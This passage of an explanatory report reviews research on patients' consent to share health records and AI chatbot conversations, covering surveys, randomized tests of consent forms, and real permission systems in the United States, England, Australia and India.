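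The pregnancy figure needs some caution because 54 percent of the participants were male, and some may have answered no because they had no pregnancy information to share. Others may have been influenced by the prototype's examples, which included past terminations. The reluctance to share general clinical information is harder to explain, but that category combined diagnoses, medicines and test results, so people may have felt they were giving away most of their record.

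The leaders described a very different system at their own institutions. Patients could offer their whole record for research or, at some institutions, withhold all of it. The institutions didn't usually seek consent to use de-identified data. A data analyst at one institution said that "a quarter of a percent of patients", or one in 400, had opted out. An information officer elsewhere put the share in single digits.

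Read as a measure of opinion, those figures would mean that nearly everyone accepts all research uses. Yet when patients could refuse one thing at a time, about 64% refused to let government agencies have their general clinical information. Part of this gap must come from the difference between real and hypothetical choices. But some of the institutions had no opt-out, and those that had one often didn't make it obvious. One leader said that patients sign terms and conditions at their first visit, and that staff don't explicitly ask whether they want to opt out. If patients don't know they can opt out, their failure to do so doesn't show that they accept research use of their data.

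Several leaders doubted that patients could handle so many choices. One, who treated many people over 75, expected them to need someone to explain the system, which would take more than five minutes. In the survey, however, patients with higher health literacy were less likely to want the platform. One such patient considered the existing legal safeguards sufficient. This finding contradicts the leaders' prediction about who would be interested, but their worry about who would cope may still be right, since patients who want the platform may struggle to use it.

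People with greater privacy concerns were also less likely to say they would use the platform, although they seem to have the most to gain from it. They may have distrusted the platform as much as they distrusted the researchers. Other participants doubted that it would be worth their time, and some wanted to see the results of studies that used their data. Lu and colleagues suggest that the software could ask a patient a few questions about her attitudes, use the answers to fill in her settings, and let her correct them.

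The leaders' other main objection was that refusals would distort research. If people who distrust the government or medical researchers withdraw their records, a model trained on the rest will learn less about patients like them. Some patients raised the same concern. This is a real drawback of granular control, but a survey of preferences can't measure the distortion, because its size depends on who actually refuses and which data they withhold.

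### Choosing between imperfect arrangements

People can easily want every safeguard when a survey covers them one at a time. In a discrete choice experiment, they have to make trade-offs, because they choose between hypothetical arrangements that differ in several features at once. From many such choices, researchers can estimate how much weight people give to each feature.

Wagner, Zhang and colleagues used this method with a nationally representative sample in *US Residents’ Preferences for Sharing of Electronic Health Record and Genetic Information* (2023). One group of 790 people chose between arrangements for sharing genetic information, and another of 751 chose between arrangements for sharing health records. The arrangements varied in where patients learned about the sharing, whether the data were de-identified, whether companies could use them commercially, how long the organisation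 kept biological samples, and the purpose of sharing.

In the usual model for such experiments, each arrangement gets a score, V, which is the sum of the weights of its features. The probability that someone prefers arrangement A to arrangement B is then:

P(A) = e^V(A) / (e^V(A) + e^V(B))

If A and B differ in only one feature, this simplifies to OR / (1 + OR), where OR is the odds ratio for that feature. An odds ratio of 1 means the feature makes no difference, so people choose each arrangement half the time.

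For genetic information, the right to opt out of sharing with commercial companies had an odds ratio of 4.26 (confidence interval 3.42 to 5.30). People choosing between two otherwise identical arrangements would therefore pick the one with this right about 81% of the time (4.26 / 5.26), with a confidence interval of roughly 77% to 84%. For health records, the odds ratio was 2.64, or about 73%. People also strongly preferred to share de-identified rather than identified data, with an odds ratio of 3.26, or about 77%.

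The experiment measured how much Americans value having the choice, so its 73% figure doesn't mean that 73% would keep their health records from companies. Someone may want a right to refuse that she never uses. That right still matters for the design of consent, because the woman might be happy to let a drug company study her message but object if the chatbot gave her no way to refuse.

Wagner and colleagues found no significant preferences about how long an organisation kept biological samples or why it shared the data. This seems to weaken the case for expiry dates and for permissions by purpose. However, the finding on storage time may not apply to AI services, because a chatbot's memory of a pregnancy goes out of date in a way that a stored blood sample doesn't. The experiment also treated commercial use as a separate feature, so people who cared about profit could express that without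 choosing on the basis of purpose.

Another American experiment, *Consumer Willingness to Share Personal Digital Information for Health-Related Uses* (2022), found that the type of information accounted for 59% of the weight in people's choices. The user of the information accounted for 17%, the purpose for 12% and the disease for 11%. These percentages depend on which options the researchers included, so they support permissions by type of data less strongly than they seem to. The types of information ranged from walking data on a phone to bank and credit card spending, which people were very reluctant to share. The only possible users were a university hospital, a drug company and a digital technology company. If the list had included employers and insurers, the choice of user would probably have counted for more.

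In Germany, people's willingness to share health data depended heavily on the recipient. According to *Health data sharing in Germany* (2025), about 57% would share their data with health insurers for medical research, 43% with public research institutions and 29% with private ones. Two-thirds were unwilling to share it with technology companies. This can be consistent with many people giving technology companies health details when they use a chatbot, because they do that to get an answer and the survey asked about research.

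*Public perceptions of health data sharing for artificial intelligence research* (2026) describes British focus groups in which people thought companies were driven by profit but would accept their involvement in AI research if patients clearly benefited. To apply that condition, patients would need more than a single on/off setting for all companies. Each request for data could name the company and explain who would benefit from the research, though patients would have to read each one.

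### Stated wishes and real choices

*Measuring the willingness to share personal health information* (2023), a review of earlier research, describes a privacy paradox in which people express concern in surveys, then give up personal data for small rewards. Choice experiments may also fail to predict what people do. Lambooij, Harmsen and colleagues (2015), in *Consistency between stated and revealed preferences*, noted that there was little evidence on whether these experiments predict real decisions in healthcare, so they set out to compare parents' answers in a choice experiment with whether those parents vaccinated their babies against hepatitis B.

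People also answer questions about systems they don't understand. In a telephone survey reported in *The Impact of Trust and the Role of the Opt-Out Mechanism* (2025), 8.9% of Germans said they already had the country's new electronic health record, when the official figure was 1%. Some of them then gave their views on sharing the data in it.

The criticism applies most strongly to the finding that 85% said they would use iAGREE. Saying yes in a survey takes little effort, whereas a real patient would have to log in, read about studies and make decisions for years. Lu and colleagues warn against using their results to predict how many people would use the system.

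NYU's result is less vulnerable to a general tendency for patients to sound more agreeable or more cautious in surveys than they are, because it compares two answers from the same people and the tendency should affect both. Patients might still react more strongly to the extra details on a screen than they would in a clinic with a doctor they liked. The drop of 26 percentage points is therefore good evidence that the details matter to patients, but weaker evidence of how many would refuse at a real visit.

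The samples are also open to criticism. NYU's patients had an average age of 37, and 81.6% had a college or postgraduate education. Half of those who tried iAGREE were 35 or younger. Respondents to the Californian surveys were older. At Davis, 87% were over 50, compared with about 45% of the clinics' patients, and at Stanford 60% were 70 or older. The findings on age also conflict. At Davis the youngest adults were the most worried about scribes, while in the English fracture clinic people over 60 were the most likely to want no AI. Both findings depend on small groups, so neither justifies different defaults for older and younger patients.

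Most people who received the Davis survey didn't reply, so their views are unknown. The 359 who expected a bad effect were 19% of those who completed the survey and 4% of those who received it. NYU's volunteers had joined an app that pays people to share their experiences with researchers. They may be more relaxed about their data than other patients, so the survey may underestimate how many people object to a vendor having it.

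iAGREE and the American surveys about scribes also included only people who could answer in English. One NYU doctor said that three-quarters of their patients spoke Spanish, which the scribe didn't support. Another had a patient with a heavy accent who asked whether the tool would understand him. The doctor didn't know, and left it off.

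## Tests of consent forms and permission screens

A clinic can learn from a survey that patients want control over their data, but not which form would give them that control. Several research teams have compared forms by assigning them to people at random, so differences in people's answers probably come from the form. Most of these tests concern medical records. The test closest to a health conversation used a chatbot interview about job hunting.

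The tests also measure different things, including how much people share, how satisfied they are, how much control they feel they have, and how much they understand. Informed consent requires understanding and free choice, so a form that people like more, or agree to more often, doesn't necessarily produce better consent.

### Boxes that start at yes or no

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *Patient Perspectives About Decisions to Share Medical Data and Biospecimens for Research*, tested how defaults affect patients' real decisions. They randomly gave 1,246 patients at two Californian academic medical centres one of four forms. The opt-in forms started blank, and patients ticked what researchers could use. The opt-out forms started with every box ticked, and patients cleared what they wanted to withhold. Each kind came in a simple version with 18 categories and a detailed version with 59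 items. Between 298 and 322 patients completed each form, and the hospitals followed their choices during the study.

Patients were more likely to share each of the 59 items on the opt-out forms than on the opt-in forms. For example, the odds of sharing their race were 1.67 times as high on the opt-out forms (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 2.62). About 7% of all patients refused to share their race with anyone, so this odds ratio means that roughly 91% shared it on the opt-in forms and 94% on the opt-out forms.

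The randomization was flawed because the 40 patients who used paper could get only an opt-in form, which could explain part of the small difference in sharing. But an analysis that adjusted for health literacy and other characteristics probably excluded these patients, since 40 people in the opt-in groups had no literacy score. That analysis still found significantly more sharing on the opt-out forms for every item except race.

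Defaults therefore affect what people share, but we can't tell from the experiment which default came closer to what they wanted. Some patients may have overlooked ticked boxes they would have cleared, and others may have skipped blank boxes they would have ticked. Researchers could find out by showing all the patients their settings a week later and asking them to correct any mistakes.

For secondary uses of a health conversation, overlooking a ticked box is worse than overlooking a blank one, which is another reason to leave the boxes blank by default. If the woman who wrote the sertraline message overlooks a blank box, a research project loses one message. If she overlooks a ticked one, the message goes to people she didn't choose, and she may be unable to get it back.

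The form's level of detail affected sharing much less than the default did. Sharing differed significantly between the simple and detailed forms for 14 of the 59 items, and for nine after adjustment. In the university's news release, *Most Patients Willing to Share Medical Records for Research Purposes* (LaFee, 2019), the senior researcher, Lucila Ohno-Machado, says a simple form could save patients time without much affecting their privacy preferences. Patients could answer separately for their own institution, non-profit institutions and companies, which gave them 177 yes-or-no choices on the detailed form and 54 on the simple one.

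But the averages can be equal even when individual choices are wrong. The detailed form listed mental health medicines separately, so the woman could have withheld her sertraline and shared her other prescriptions. The simple form would have made her share or withhold all her medicines. If half the patients in her position shared everything and half shared nothing, the average might match the detailed form's, although none of them got what they wanted.

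About 73% of patients shared selectively, while 23% shared everything with everyone and 4% shared nothing. An all-or-nothing form would have made the 909 patients who shared selectively either share data they wanted to withhold or withhold everything.

Patients' choices depended more on the recipient than on the type of data. Only 3.7% of patients refused to share anything with their own institution, compared with 28.3% for non-profit institutions and 47.4% for companies. The share who withheld a given item from everyone varied less, from about 6% for age to 16% for adoption history. A short form that asked only about recipients would therefore have captured much of what these patients cared about.

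Another American experiment suggests that people may accept a single choice if they can see what happens afterwards. In *A Survey of U.S Adults' Opinions*, researchers randomly showed 2,601 people one of eight descriptions of consent for a national genetic study. Under broad consent, 64% said they would share their samples and information, compared with 72% to 75% under study-by-study consent, a menu of choices or dynamic consent. The gap essentially disappeared when the description also promised a website showing which studies were using a participant's information and what they had learned.

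These answers were about an imagined study, and people may never visit such a website. *Studying the impact of translational genomic research* describes a larger survey of 13,000 people, in which about two-thirds were willing to take part whatever the type of consent. Neither result gives researchers much reason to expect that granular permissions alone will greatly increase participation, so the argument for them has to be that they give people the choices they want.

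### Extra information that people can ignore

*Does an interactive trust-enhanced electronic consent improve patient experiences* (Harle, Golembiewski and colleagues, 2019) tested whether more information improves consent. In the waiting rooms of four family medicine clinics in Florida, 734 patients used a tablet to make a real decision about whether to let researchers use their identifiable medical records in future, unspecified studies.

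The researchers assigned patients at random to one of three versions. The standard version contained the information that federal rules require. The interactive version added links to definitions and examples of studies. The trust-enhanced version had the same links, plus factual messages about research rules, researchers' training and data security.

About 94% of patients agreed, with almost no difference between versions. The researchers asked them about their satisfaction and how well they thought they had understood the form, first at once and then by telephone. Golembiewski, Mainous and colleagues (2021), in *An Electronic Tool to Support Patient-Centered Broad Consent*, added the results after six months:

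| | Standard | Interactive | Trust-enhanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Satisfaction (1–5), at once** | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.3 |
| **After one week** | 4.5 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| **After six months** | 3.8 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| **Felt understanding (0–100), at once** | 80 | 77 | 80 |
| **After one week** | 84 | 83 | 83 |
| **After six months** | 58 | 72 | 90 |

None of the differences was significant at first or after a week. At six months, the trust-enhanced group scored 32 points higher than the standard group on felt understanding, nearly twice the standard deviation of individual scores. That would be a remarkably large effect for a form that patients typically spent under three minutes on.

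There are good reasons to doubt this result. Only 20 of the 491 patients who had links opened any, so the linked information can't explain it. Patients in the trust-enhanced group also felt they understood the form better six months later than just after reading it. The staff collecting the data knew which version each patient had used, and may have unintentionally influenced the answers. By six months, 224 of the 734 patients had dropped out, although adjusting for this made little difference.

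The two papers also give conflicting scores for patients' factual knowledge. Harle and colleagues report that the trust-enhanced group averaged 3.9 on a five-point scale after one week, while Golembiewski and colleagues report an average of 5.2 on a six-point scale.

Golembiewski and colleagues suggest that merely offering more information made researchers seem open, which might have protected patients' trust when they later heard news of data breaches. They had no data to test this. The six-month result would be convincing only if another trial repeated it with interviewers who didn't know which form each patient had used.

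At NYU, by contrast, a longer description of an AI scribe cut agreement by 26 percentage points. The studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that NYU's patients had to read about data storage and corporate involvement, while Florida's patients could ignore the links and the messages added there were mostly reassuring. If a chatbot company uses a link to disclose that contractors may read chats, probably very few users will see the disclosure.

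Giving consent was also harder for some of the Florida patients than for others. After adjustment for other characteristics, patients with a master's degree or higher scored about one point more out of five on factual knowledge than those who hadn't finished high school, and took about two minutes less. Black patients spent longer on the form than white patients, but scored lower on knowledge and felt less free in their decision. A company that looked only at average completion time would not see which patients had the most difficulty.

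### Agreement without understanding

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) compared how well people thought they understood a privacy policy with how well they did on a quiz about it. They asked 293 parents to imagine that their young child wanted to use a learning app. Each parent saw the same privacy policy on one of six randomly assigned screens, then answered six questions about it. Five correct answers counted as a pass.

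Some screens highlighted the important terms, explained them in plain language, or split the policy into sections that stayed visible for at least five seconds. Another showed a short illustrated slide show after the full policy.

| Screen | Passed first time | Felt they understood | Found the process a burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 17% | 82% | 17% |
| Highlighted | 19% | 82% | 19% |
| Highlighted, in timed sections | 31% | 88% | 25% |
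| Highlighted, with explanations* | 21% | 87% | 41% |
| Timed sections, with explanations* | 15% | 86% | 44% |
| Plain text, then slides* | 42% | 89% | 31% |

*On these screens, parents who failed had to review the material and retake the quiz, which probably added to the burden.*

The slide show had the highest pass rate, but with only about 50 parents per screen, its advantage over plain text wasn't significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The slide show also presented the main terms twice, so repetition may have helped more than the pictures. On every screen, far more parents felt they understood the policy than passed the quiz.

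Three of the screens let parents agree whatever their score. On these, 107 of the 110 parents who failed agreed, as did 31 of the 32 who passed. Parents who passed made up 22.5% of everyone shown these screens (32 of 142) and also 22.5% of those who agreed (31 of 138). A company would therefore learn nothing about whether a parent understood the policy from seeing that she had tapped "I agree".

These parents had little at stake, because the researchers had built the app for the study and were paying them to take part, so people might read more carefully before sharing their own medical history. But the Florida patients, who were deciding about their real records, averaged only 3.5 out of 5 on basic facts about what they had read.

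A company could require users to pass a quiz before their consent counted, but on the three screens with a retake, only 67 of 151 parents had passed after both attempts. The retake may have made passing easier, since parents knew which of their first answers were wrong.

A chatbot should not make the woman pass a quiz before it answers her question about sertraline. It could answer her first and require the quiz only for permission to use her data in training or research, leaving those permissions off if she failed or skipped it. This would protect her, but it might also exclude people with less education from research. In Ma and colleagues' study, 12% of parents in the high-school group passed on the first try, compared with 32% of those with graduate degrees.

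### One screen or several

Pakianathan and colleagues showed seven heart patients, aged 55 to 74, two prototypes for sharing data from devices such as fitness trackers. One put all the recipients and purposes on a single screen. The other used several screens and let patients choose which data each recipient could have. Every patient tried both, and the researchers varied the order.

The patients' ratings of usability, workload, control over their information and willingness to share didn't differ significantly between the single-screen and multi-step prototypes. Willingness averaged 5.0 out of 7 for both. Perceived control averaged 5.62 for the single screen and 4.86 for the multi-step version.

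This doesn't show that the two designs work equally well. With seven people, one or two unusual answers can move an average a long way, so only a very large difference would be significant. The gap in perceived control was 0.76 points. Assuming a correlation of 0.5 between patients' two ratings, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.6 to 2.2, so the single screen might make people feel anywhere from slightly less to much more in control.

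If the true effect were half a standard deviation, a study of this kind with seven people would detect it about one time in five. The study would need about 34 people to detect it four times in five.

In interviews, most participants preferred the multi-step version, but the paper's wording, "most (n=7)", doesn't make clear whether all seven did. If each had chosen by coin toss, the chance of all seven picking that version would be 1 in 128, and the chance of at least six picking it would be 1 in 16. The result is therefore fairly strong evidence of a preference if all seven agreed, but much weaker if one disagreed.

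One patient found the multi-step version slower but easier to revise and control. Another said it "requires time and attention". Patients may value detailed control but not want to use it every time.

Several patients also wanted the form to state clearly at the start how AI would use their data. One assumed that AI was already involved whenever researchers or doctors received data, and another felt "powerless" about it. Without waiting for a larger study, a clinic could name the AI tool on the first screen and put the control for it there too.

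Hu and colleagues tested the iAGREE portal with 40 people in two rounds of 20. Participants completed five tasks, such as declining a request and changing an earlier decision, then rated the portal from 1 to 7, where lower scores were better. The average score improved from 2.52 in the first round to 1.81 in the second, after the researchers clarified the instructions.

Both scores are good, but the improvement is uncertain. The reported averages and standard deviations give a 95% confidence interval for the change that runs from about 0.2 points worse to 1.6 points better. The second group was also younger, with 19 of its 20 members under 40, compared with 15 in the first. Nobody used a different form for comparison, so the ratings can't show that iAGREE produces better decisions than a single question would.

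Participants' questions were more revealing than their ratings. One asked whether withholding mental health information would mean sharing nothing. A patient who believed that might share her mental health records just to stay in a study, even though the form let her withhold them. Others weren't sure whether agreeing to share samples meant giving new ones. The researchers added explanations of the portal's purpose and how to change past decisions, and the second group had fewer questions about these.

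Participants also suggested reducing the consent burden by sending patients requests only from studies they qualified for, which would save time without taking away any real choice.

### Editing a chat before sharing it

*Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026) comes closest to testing a permission screen for health conversations. A chatbot interviewed 188 Americans about using AI in job interviews. Afterwards, 66 people submitted their transcripts unchanged, 62 could edit them freely, and 60 could edit them with AI help. The AI underlined personal details such as names, employers and dates, and people could replace each one with a suggested placeholder or vaguer phrase, or leave it alone.

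People who edited with AI help removed 41% of the personal details. Those who edited freely increased the number by 2.6%, because some added information. The final transcripts contained an average of 0.11 personal details per message with AI help, 0.26 with free editing and 0.25 with no editing. The answers remained about equally relevant, clear and specific in all three groups.

Editing freely did not make people's transcripts any more private, yet they felt almost as protected as those who edited with AI help. Asked on a five-point scale whether editing had improved their sense of control over their privacy, people who edited freely averaged 3.92 and those with AI help averaged 4.08, which was not a significant difference. The two groups were also nearly equally confident about what they had shared.

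With the AI-aided version, participants who had disclosed more personal details removed a smaller share of them. The quarter with the fewest details removed 62% on average, while the quarter with the most removed 36%. People who write long, detailed accounts of their health might therefore need stronger protection than a series of suggestions.

After the editing, the researchers asked both groups for permission to keep the original transcripts as well. People could refuse without losing any pay, but everyone agreed. They may have trusted the researchers, or seen the edits as protection against other readers. But some may have just accepted one more request at the end of a study, and so undone much of their editing. A health chatbot that let the woman remove details before sharing a chat with a university shouldn't then ask her for the original by default.

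Job interviews are a less sensitive topic than pregnancy or mental illness. The study also counted only recognisable personal details and did not measure how easily someone could identify the person from the rest of the story. The editing took place after the interview, so it limited what the researchers received but not what the chatbot had already processed. It therefore suits secondary uses such as research, but does not help someone who regrets telling the chatbot.

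### Which outcomes bear on valid consent

Tested understanding is the most relevant of these outcomes, but its value depends on the quiz questions. A health chatbot's quiz should test whether users know who might read their messages and what would happen to their data if they withdrew consent. Questions about minor terms would make consent harder to give without making it better informed.

The number of people who agree is a poor measure of consent. A company that chose its screens by this number would tend to favour pre-ticked boxes and short descriptions that leave out the vendor. But when changing only the default changes how many people share, as it did in California, the difference shows that at least some of the recorded answers don't reflect a settled decision. The sharing figures alone don't identify which ones.

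Satisfaction matters because people may abandon a form they dislike, but someone can feel satisfied or in control because she has misunderstood the terms. Perceived voluntariness is more relevant, because consent must be free. The Florida trial measured it and found no early difference between versions, but a tablet in a waiting room can't reproduce the pressure a patient feels when her own doctor asks why she has refused a scribe.

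None of these experiments measured how closely people's recorded permissions matched what they would choose after a full explanation. Researchers could do this by having people complete a form, going through each use of their data with them in person, and counting how many answers they changed. Timing each form would also show how many extra minutes people spent per mistake avoided. A chatbot company could then compare a three-switch screen with a thirty-switch one by how often users' settings differed from the choices they made after the explanation.

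## Permission systems in real use

Most experiments with consent forms end when people submit their answers. In a working system, those answers can keep a doctor from seeing part of a record or a researcher from including a patient in a study. The systems described here show what people did when their choices had such consequences. However, they govern medical records and research data, not conversations with AI, so their figures can't predict how many chatbot users would change a setting.

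### One clinic in Indiana

*Patient Preferences in Controlling Access to Their Electronic Health Records*, by Schwartz, Caine and colleagues, describes the Indiana trial, which let patients restrict what their own doctors and nurses could see. Researchers approached 139 patients at a primary care clinic in late 2013, and 105 joined. Each sat at a computer with a research assistant and chose whose access to restrict, what to hide, and which years of their life to cover. They could hide the whole record or any of five kinds of information: mental health, drug and alcohol use, sexual health and pregnancy, sexually transmitted infections, and HIV. If a patient set no restrictions, everyone at the clinic could see the full record.

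Sixty patients (57%) left their records open, and 45 (43%) restricted at least one member of staff. Thirty-six of those 45 hid the entire record from somebody, and the other nine hid only part of it. Sixteen patients hid everything from all the doctors, and five hid everything from the whole clinic. Four hid mental health information. Nobody hid HIV information as a category, although about half the records contained an HIV test or other HIV-related information.

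It seems unlikely that so many patients wanted their doctors to see nothing. Patients could hide the whole record by ticking one box, but to hide part of it they had to work out which category covered the information that worried them. Schwartz and colleagues also wonder whether some people who blocked access thought they were granting it. The researchers had warned patients that a restriction might hide something important, but explained little about how the clinic used its records, such as nurses opening them to renew prescriptions. A patient who blocked every nurse might therefore have made it harder to get her next prescription. The trial is good evidence that many patients wanted some limit on access, but much weaker evidence that they chose the right one.

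### What the Indiana system left visible

After making their choices, 96% of the patients agreed that only people who should have access to their records now had it. Some of them were probably wrong. Leventhal, Cummins and colleagues explain in *Designing a System for Patients Controlling Providers' Access* that the software could hide coded entries, such as diagnoses, test results and prescriptions, but couldn't remove sensitive passages from doctors' notes. They demonstrate this with a fictitious patient who has hidden her mental health information. A search for alprazolam, an anxiety drug, no longer finds her three pharmacy records, but it still finds two discharge summaries and a visit note.

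The researchers didn't tell patients that restricted information could still appear in their doctors' notes, because they thought the difference between coded data and free text would be hard to explain. Patients didn't need to understand that difference; "Your doctor's notes may still mention this" would have been enough. Six patients restricted a type of sensitive information without knowing how little that might hide. Software now reads free text much better than it did in 2013, but it still misses some sensitive passages, so patients would still need the warning.

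Medicines caused another problem because the system hid a drug only if it had no common use outside the sensitive categories. Some older antidepressants stayed visible because doctors also prescribe them for nerve pain. If the woman who wrote the sertraline message had been a patient there, her privacy would have depended on someone's judgement about whether sertraline had other common uses.

In Leventhal and colleagues' system, if a patient hid HIV information, negative test results were hidden as well as positive ones. Otherwise, staff could have inferred that a missing result was positive. For a similar reason, the system didn't alert staff when anything was hidden.

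### How often staff broke the glass

In *Provider Responses to Patients Controlling Access to their Electronic Health Records*, Tierney, Alpert and colleagues (2015) followed eight doctors and 23 other staff for six months at a clinic where patients could restrict access to their records. Staff could override a patient's restrictions by clicking a button labelled "Break Glass", and the system logged each use. Forty-three patients with restrictions returned to the clinic during the study, and staff overrode the restrictions of six of them (14%), ten times in all. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for that percentage is wide, from about 7% to 27%.

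Staff also clicked the override button 92 times for patients who weren't in the trial and so had nothing hidden. Every record looked the same, and staff didn't know which patients had joined. They could only guess when something might be missing, and nine out of ten overrides revealed nothing new.

This secrecy also makes the low override rate hard to interpret. Doctors may have rarely needed the hidden information, or they may not have looked for a prescription because they didn't know it was missing. Staff opened the records of returning patients only 126 times over 261 visits, so in many visits they wouldn't have noticed a restriction.

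Among the clinicians, 54% agreed that patients should control who sees their records, but 58% thought restrictions could harm their relationships with patients, and 71% thought the quality of care would suffer. These figures reflect opinions at one small clinic and don't measure actual harm. The trial was also too small to rule out harm. Even if none of the 43 patients had come to harm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 7%, and a dangerous drug interaction caused by a hidden prescription would probably be much rarer than that.

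Almost half of the patients agreed that blocking a clinician could affect their relationship with that person, which may have stopped some of them from setting a limit they wanted. The system could have notified doctors that a patient had hidden something, without naming the category. Doctors would then have known when to ask, but patients would have been exposed to awkward questions.

### iCONCUR and its two sets of figures

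iCONCUR, the forerunner of iAGREE, let patients in California decide which parts of their records researchers could use. Kim, Bell and colleagues (2016), in *ICONCUR*, tested it in four outpatient clinics at an academic medical centre. Of the patients offered access, 394 joined the study, and 126 of these (32%) went to the website to set their choices by type of data and recipient. According to Soohoo and colleagues, patients had 37 categories of data to choose from, and could decide separately about researchers at non-profit organisations, companies and academic medical centres.

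Most participants agreed to share most of their data and samples. They were most willing to share demographic details and body measurements, and least willing to share family history and financial information. They also withheld more items from companies than from other recipients. Patients from an HIV clinic were more willing to share than those from general medicine clinics. This is consistent with the Indiana result, in which nobody singled out HIV information, and both findings suggest that designers should not decide for patients which conditions they will want to hide. The reluctance to share family history is also relevant to the sertraline message, which mentions the woman's sister.

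Later papers give a much larger number of users. Hu and colleagues write that over 1,200 participants used iCONCUR, but the pilot they cite had 394. The discrepancy probably arose because two studies shared a name. A project page from the Division of Biomedical Informatics at the University of California, San Diego, describes the pilot as finished and sets out a plan for a second study of 1,200 patients, comparing a simple form with a detailed one. This plan matches the trial of opt-in and opt-out forms that Kim and colleagues published in 2019, in which 1,246 patients completed their choices.

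The two studies also differ in what they counted. In the pilot, about a third of participants used the website. In the second study, the main task was filling in the form, and patients received a $10 gift card for it. Of the 1,582 people who signed up, 79% finished, and most of them shared some things and withheld others. The hospitals also sent them reports on research that used their records, and let them change their answers. Patients therefore seem quite able to make detailed choices when someone gives them the form, but fewer will do it if they have to go to a website.

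### What silence meant in South Carolina

From 2011, patients at the Medical University of South Carolina could refuse research on a paper form they signed at registration. In an early attempt to transfer these answers to a database, staff copied close to 14% of them incorrectly. *A population-based approach for implementing change* (Marshall, Oates and colleagues, 2017) describes the system that replaced the form. The university sent 59,670 patients a message through their online portal, asking whether researchers could contact them and whether researchers could use their leftover blood and tissue. Patients could answer "agree", "disagree" or "not ready to make a decision", and change their answer at any time.

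Within four months the university had 21,814 responses. In 75% of these, patients agreed to the use of leftover samples, and in 72% they agreed to contact. But nearly two-thirds of the patients hadn't answered. Counting one response per patient, about 27% of everyone asked said yes to the use of samples, and about 9% said no or weren't ready. Researchers can therefore use samples from about 27% of patients if the hospital treats silence as a no, or about 91% if it treats silence as a yes.

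The practical argument for opt-out systems has some force. A 2023 review cited by Soohoo and colleagues found that opt-in procedures generally produce lower consent rates and may produce less representative samples. But the 64 percentage points between the two figures are people who gave no answer, so a hospital can't honestly say they agreed.

The people who do answer may also be unusually willing. When the university asked 264 women the same questions on the examination room computer in an obstetrics clinic, only 55% agreed to the use of samples and 52% to contact. Pregnant women may feel differently about research than other patients do, or they may have felt hurried. People who dislike research may also ignore a portal message but say no when a clinic asks them directly.

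### Dynamic consent in Australia

Dynamic consent works as intended only if people keep returning to the website. Australia has two notable examples, but the published figures mostly cover first-time use.

CTRL, pronounced "control", is a permission system for participants in Australian Genomics, a national research programme that planned to offer genomic testing to up to 5,000 people with rare diseases or cancer. Haas, Teare and colleagues (2021) describe its design in *‘CTRL’*. Participants can choose how researchers may reuse their samples and data, say which results they want to receive, follow their progress through the study and contact the team. CTRL translates their choices into standard codes that software can read. Researchers normally attach such codes to a whole dataset, but CTRL attaches them to each person's data, so two participants in the same study can set different rules.

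The team built CTRL as a website instead of a phone app because long and complex information is easier to read on a larger screen and a website costs less to maintain. They acknowledge that people might open an app more often, and that a website can't send phone notifications as an app can. They left patients' experiences of CTRL to a later study, so their paper shows that a research programme can build such a system, but not how many participants sign up, return, change a choice or withdraw.

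ATHENA, a health research programme in Queensland, aims eventually to recruit more than a million people. In *Insights from the Development of a Dynamic Consent Platform*, Xiong, Bonner and colleagues (2024) report a small test of using ATHENA's platform to recruit for a clinical trial. They randomly selected 99 of 615 people already in the programme. They reached 67, of whom 59 agreed to receive the platform, 44 logged on, and 22 registered for the trial.

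Fewer than half of those selected ever saw the platform, even though they had already joined a research programme. Most of the rest were lost before any consent screen could put them off, because the team couldn't reach 32 people and another eight said no. Fifteen agreed but never logged on, which is the best sign here that people found the system too much trouble or just forgot. The 22 who logged on but didn't register aren't necessarily a failure, since a good consent system should let people read about a trial and decide against it.

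Feedback on the platform was 78% positive on average, but the survey was hosted on the platform, so it missed people who never logged on. These figures also cover only one recruitment drive. The main promise of dynamic consent is that people will keep their choices up to date, and testing that would require counting return visits, changed choices and withdrawals over several years.

### Three national systems

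**Australia's My Health Record** is an online summary of a person's medicines, test results and other documents. It began in 2012 as an opt-in system. By mid-2018 it had about six million users, including some whom the government had enrolled automatically during trials. The government then created a record for everyone who didn't opt out by the end of January 2019. About 2.5 million people, or 9.9%, opted out.

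By default, any healthcare organisation treating someone who kept their record can open it. Patients can set a code that clinics need to open the record, restrict particular documents, and check which organisations have looked. Staff can override the codes in a serious emergency. The opt-out rate doesn't measure how many people use these controls, and people who set no code may be content with the default or may not know that codes exist.

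**England's national data opt-out**, introduced in 2018, lets patients stop the health service from using their confidential information for research and planning, with exceptions such as legal requirements and some public health emergencies. It doesn't affect their own care, and they can reverse it at any time. The opt-out is a single choice, so patients can't use it to allow cancer research but refuse commercial research, though they can still consent to a particular study.

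For three years, fairly few people used England's national data opt-out. Then, in May 2021, the health service announced that it would collect data from family doctors' records on a larger scale than before. Newspapers and campaigners told people how to refuse, and more than a million opted out in June alone. The government postponed the plan. Even after the June surge, only about one patient in twenty had opted out.

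**India's health consent managers** come closest to the granular, expiring permissions described earlier. They are part of the Ayushman Bharat Digital Mission, a government programme that connects records held by different hospitals and laboratories. A permission works as follows:

1. The patient links her records from different providers to a health account.
2. A doctor or organisation that wants to see them sends a request to the consent manager, a service that handles permissions. The request specifies the purpose, the types of record, the dates they cover and how long access should last.
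3. The patient sees the request in an app. She can refuse it, approve it, or narrow it first, for example to prescriptions from the past six months, with access ending on Friday.
4. If she approves, the consent manager creates a digitally signed permission and notifies both sides.
5. The hospital checks the permission, encrypts the records and sends them to the requester. The consent manager passes on permissions but can't read the records.
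6. Access ends on the expiry date, or earlier if she revokes the permission. The hospital should then refuse further requests, and the permission also includes a date by which the requester must erase its copy.

The last step relies on the requester, because the consent manager doesn't hold the records and can't check whether a clinic has deleted them. Permissions are also set by type of document, such as prescription or discharge summary, rather than by topic, so a patient can withhold a discharge summary but can't remove one sentence about her mental health from it.

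India had more than 700 million health accounts by early 2025. A clinic can help a patient open one at the registration desk, and the total doesn't measure what people decide about requests for their data. Judging the permissions would require knowing how many requests people refuse or narrow, how many permissions they revoke, and how often they approve a request within seconds because a doctor is waiting.

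### Are people content, or are the controls hidden or tiring?

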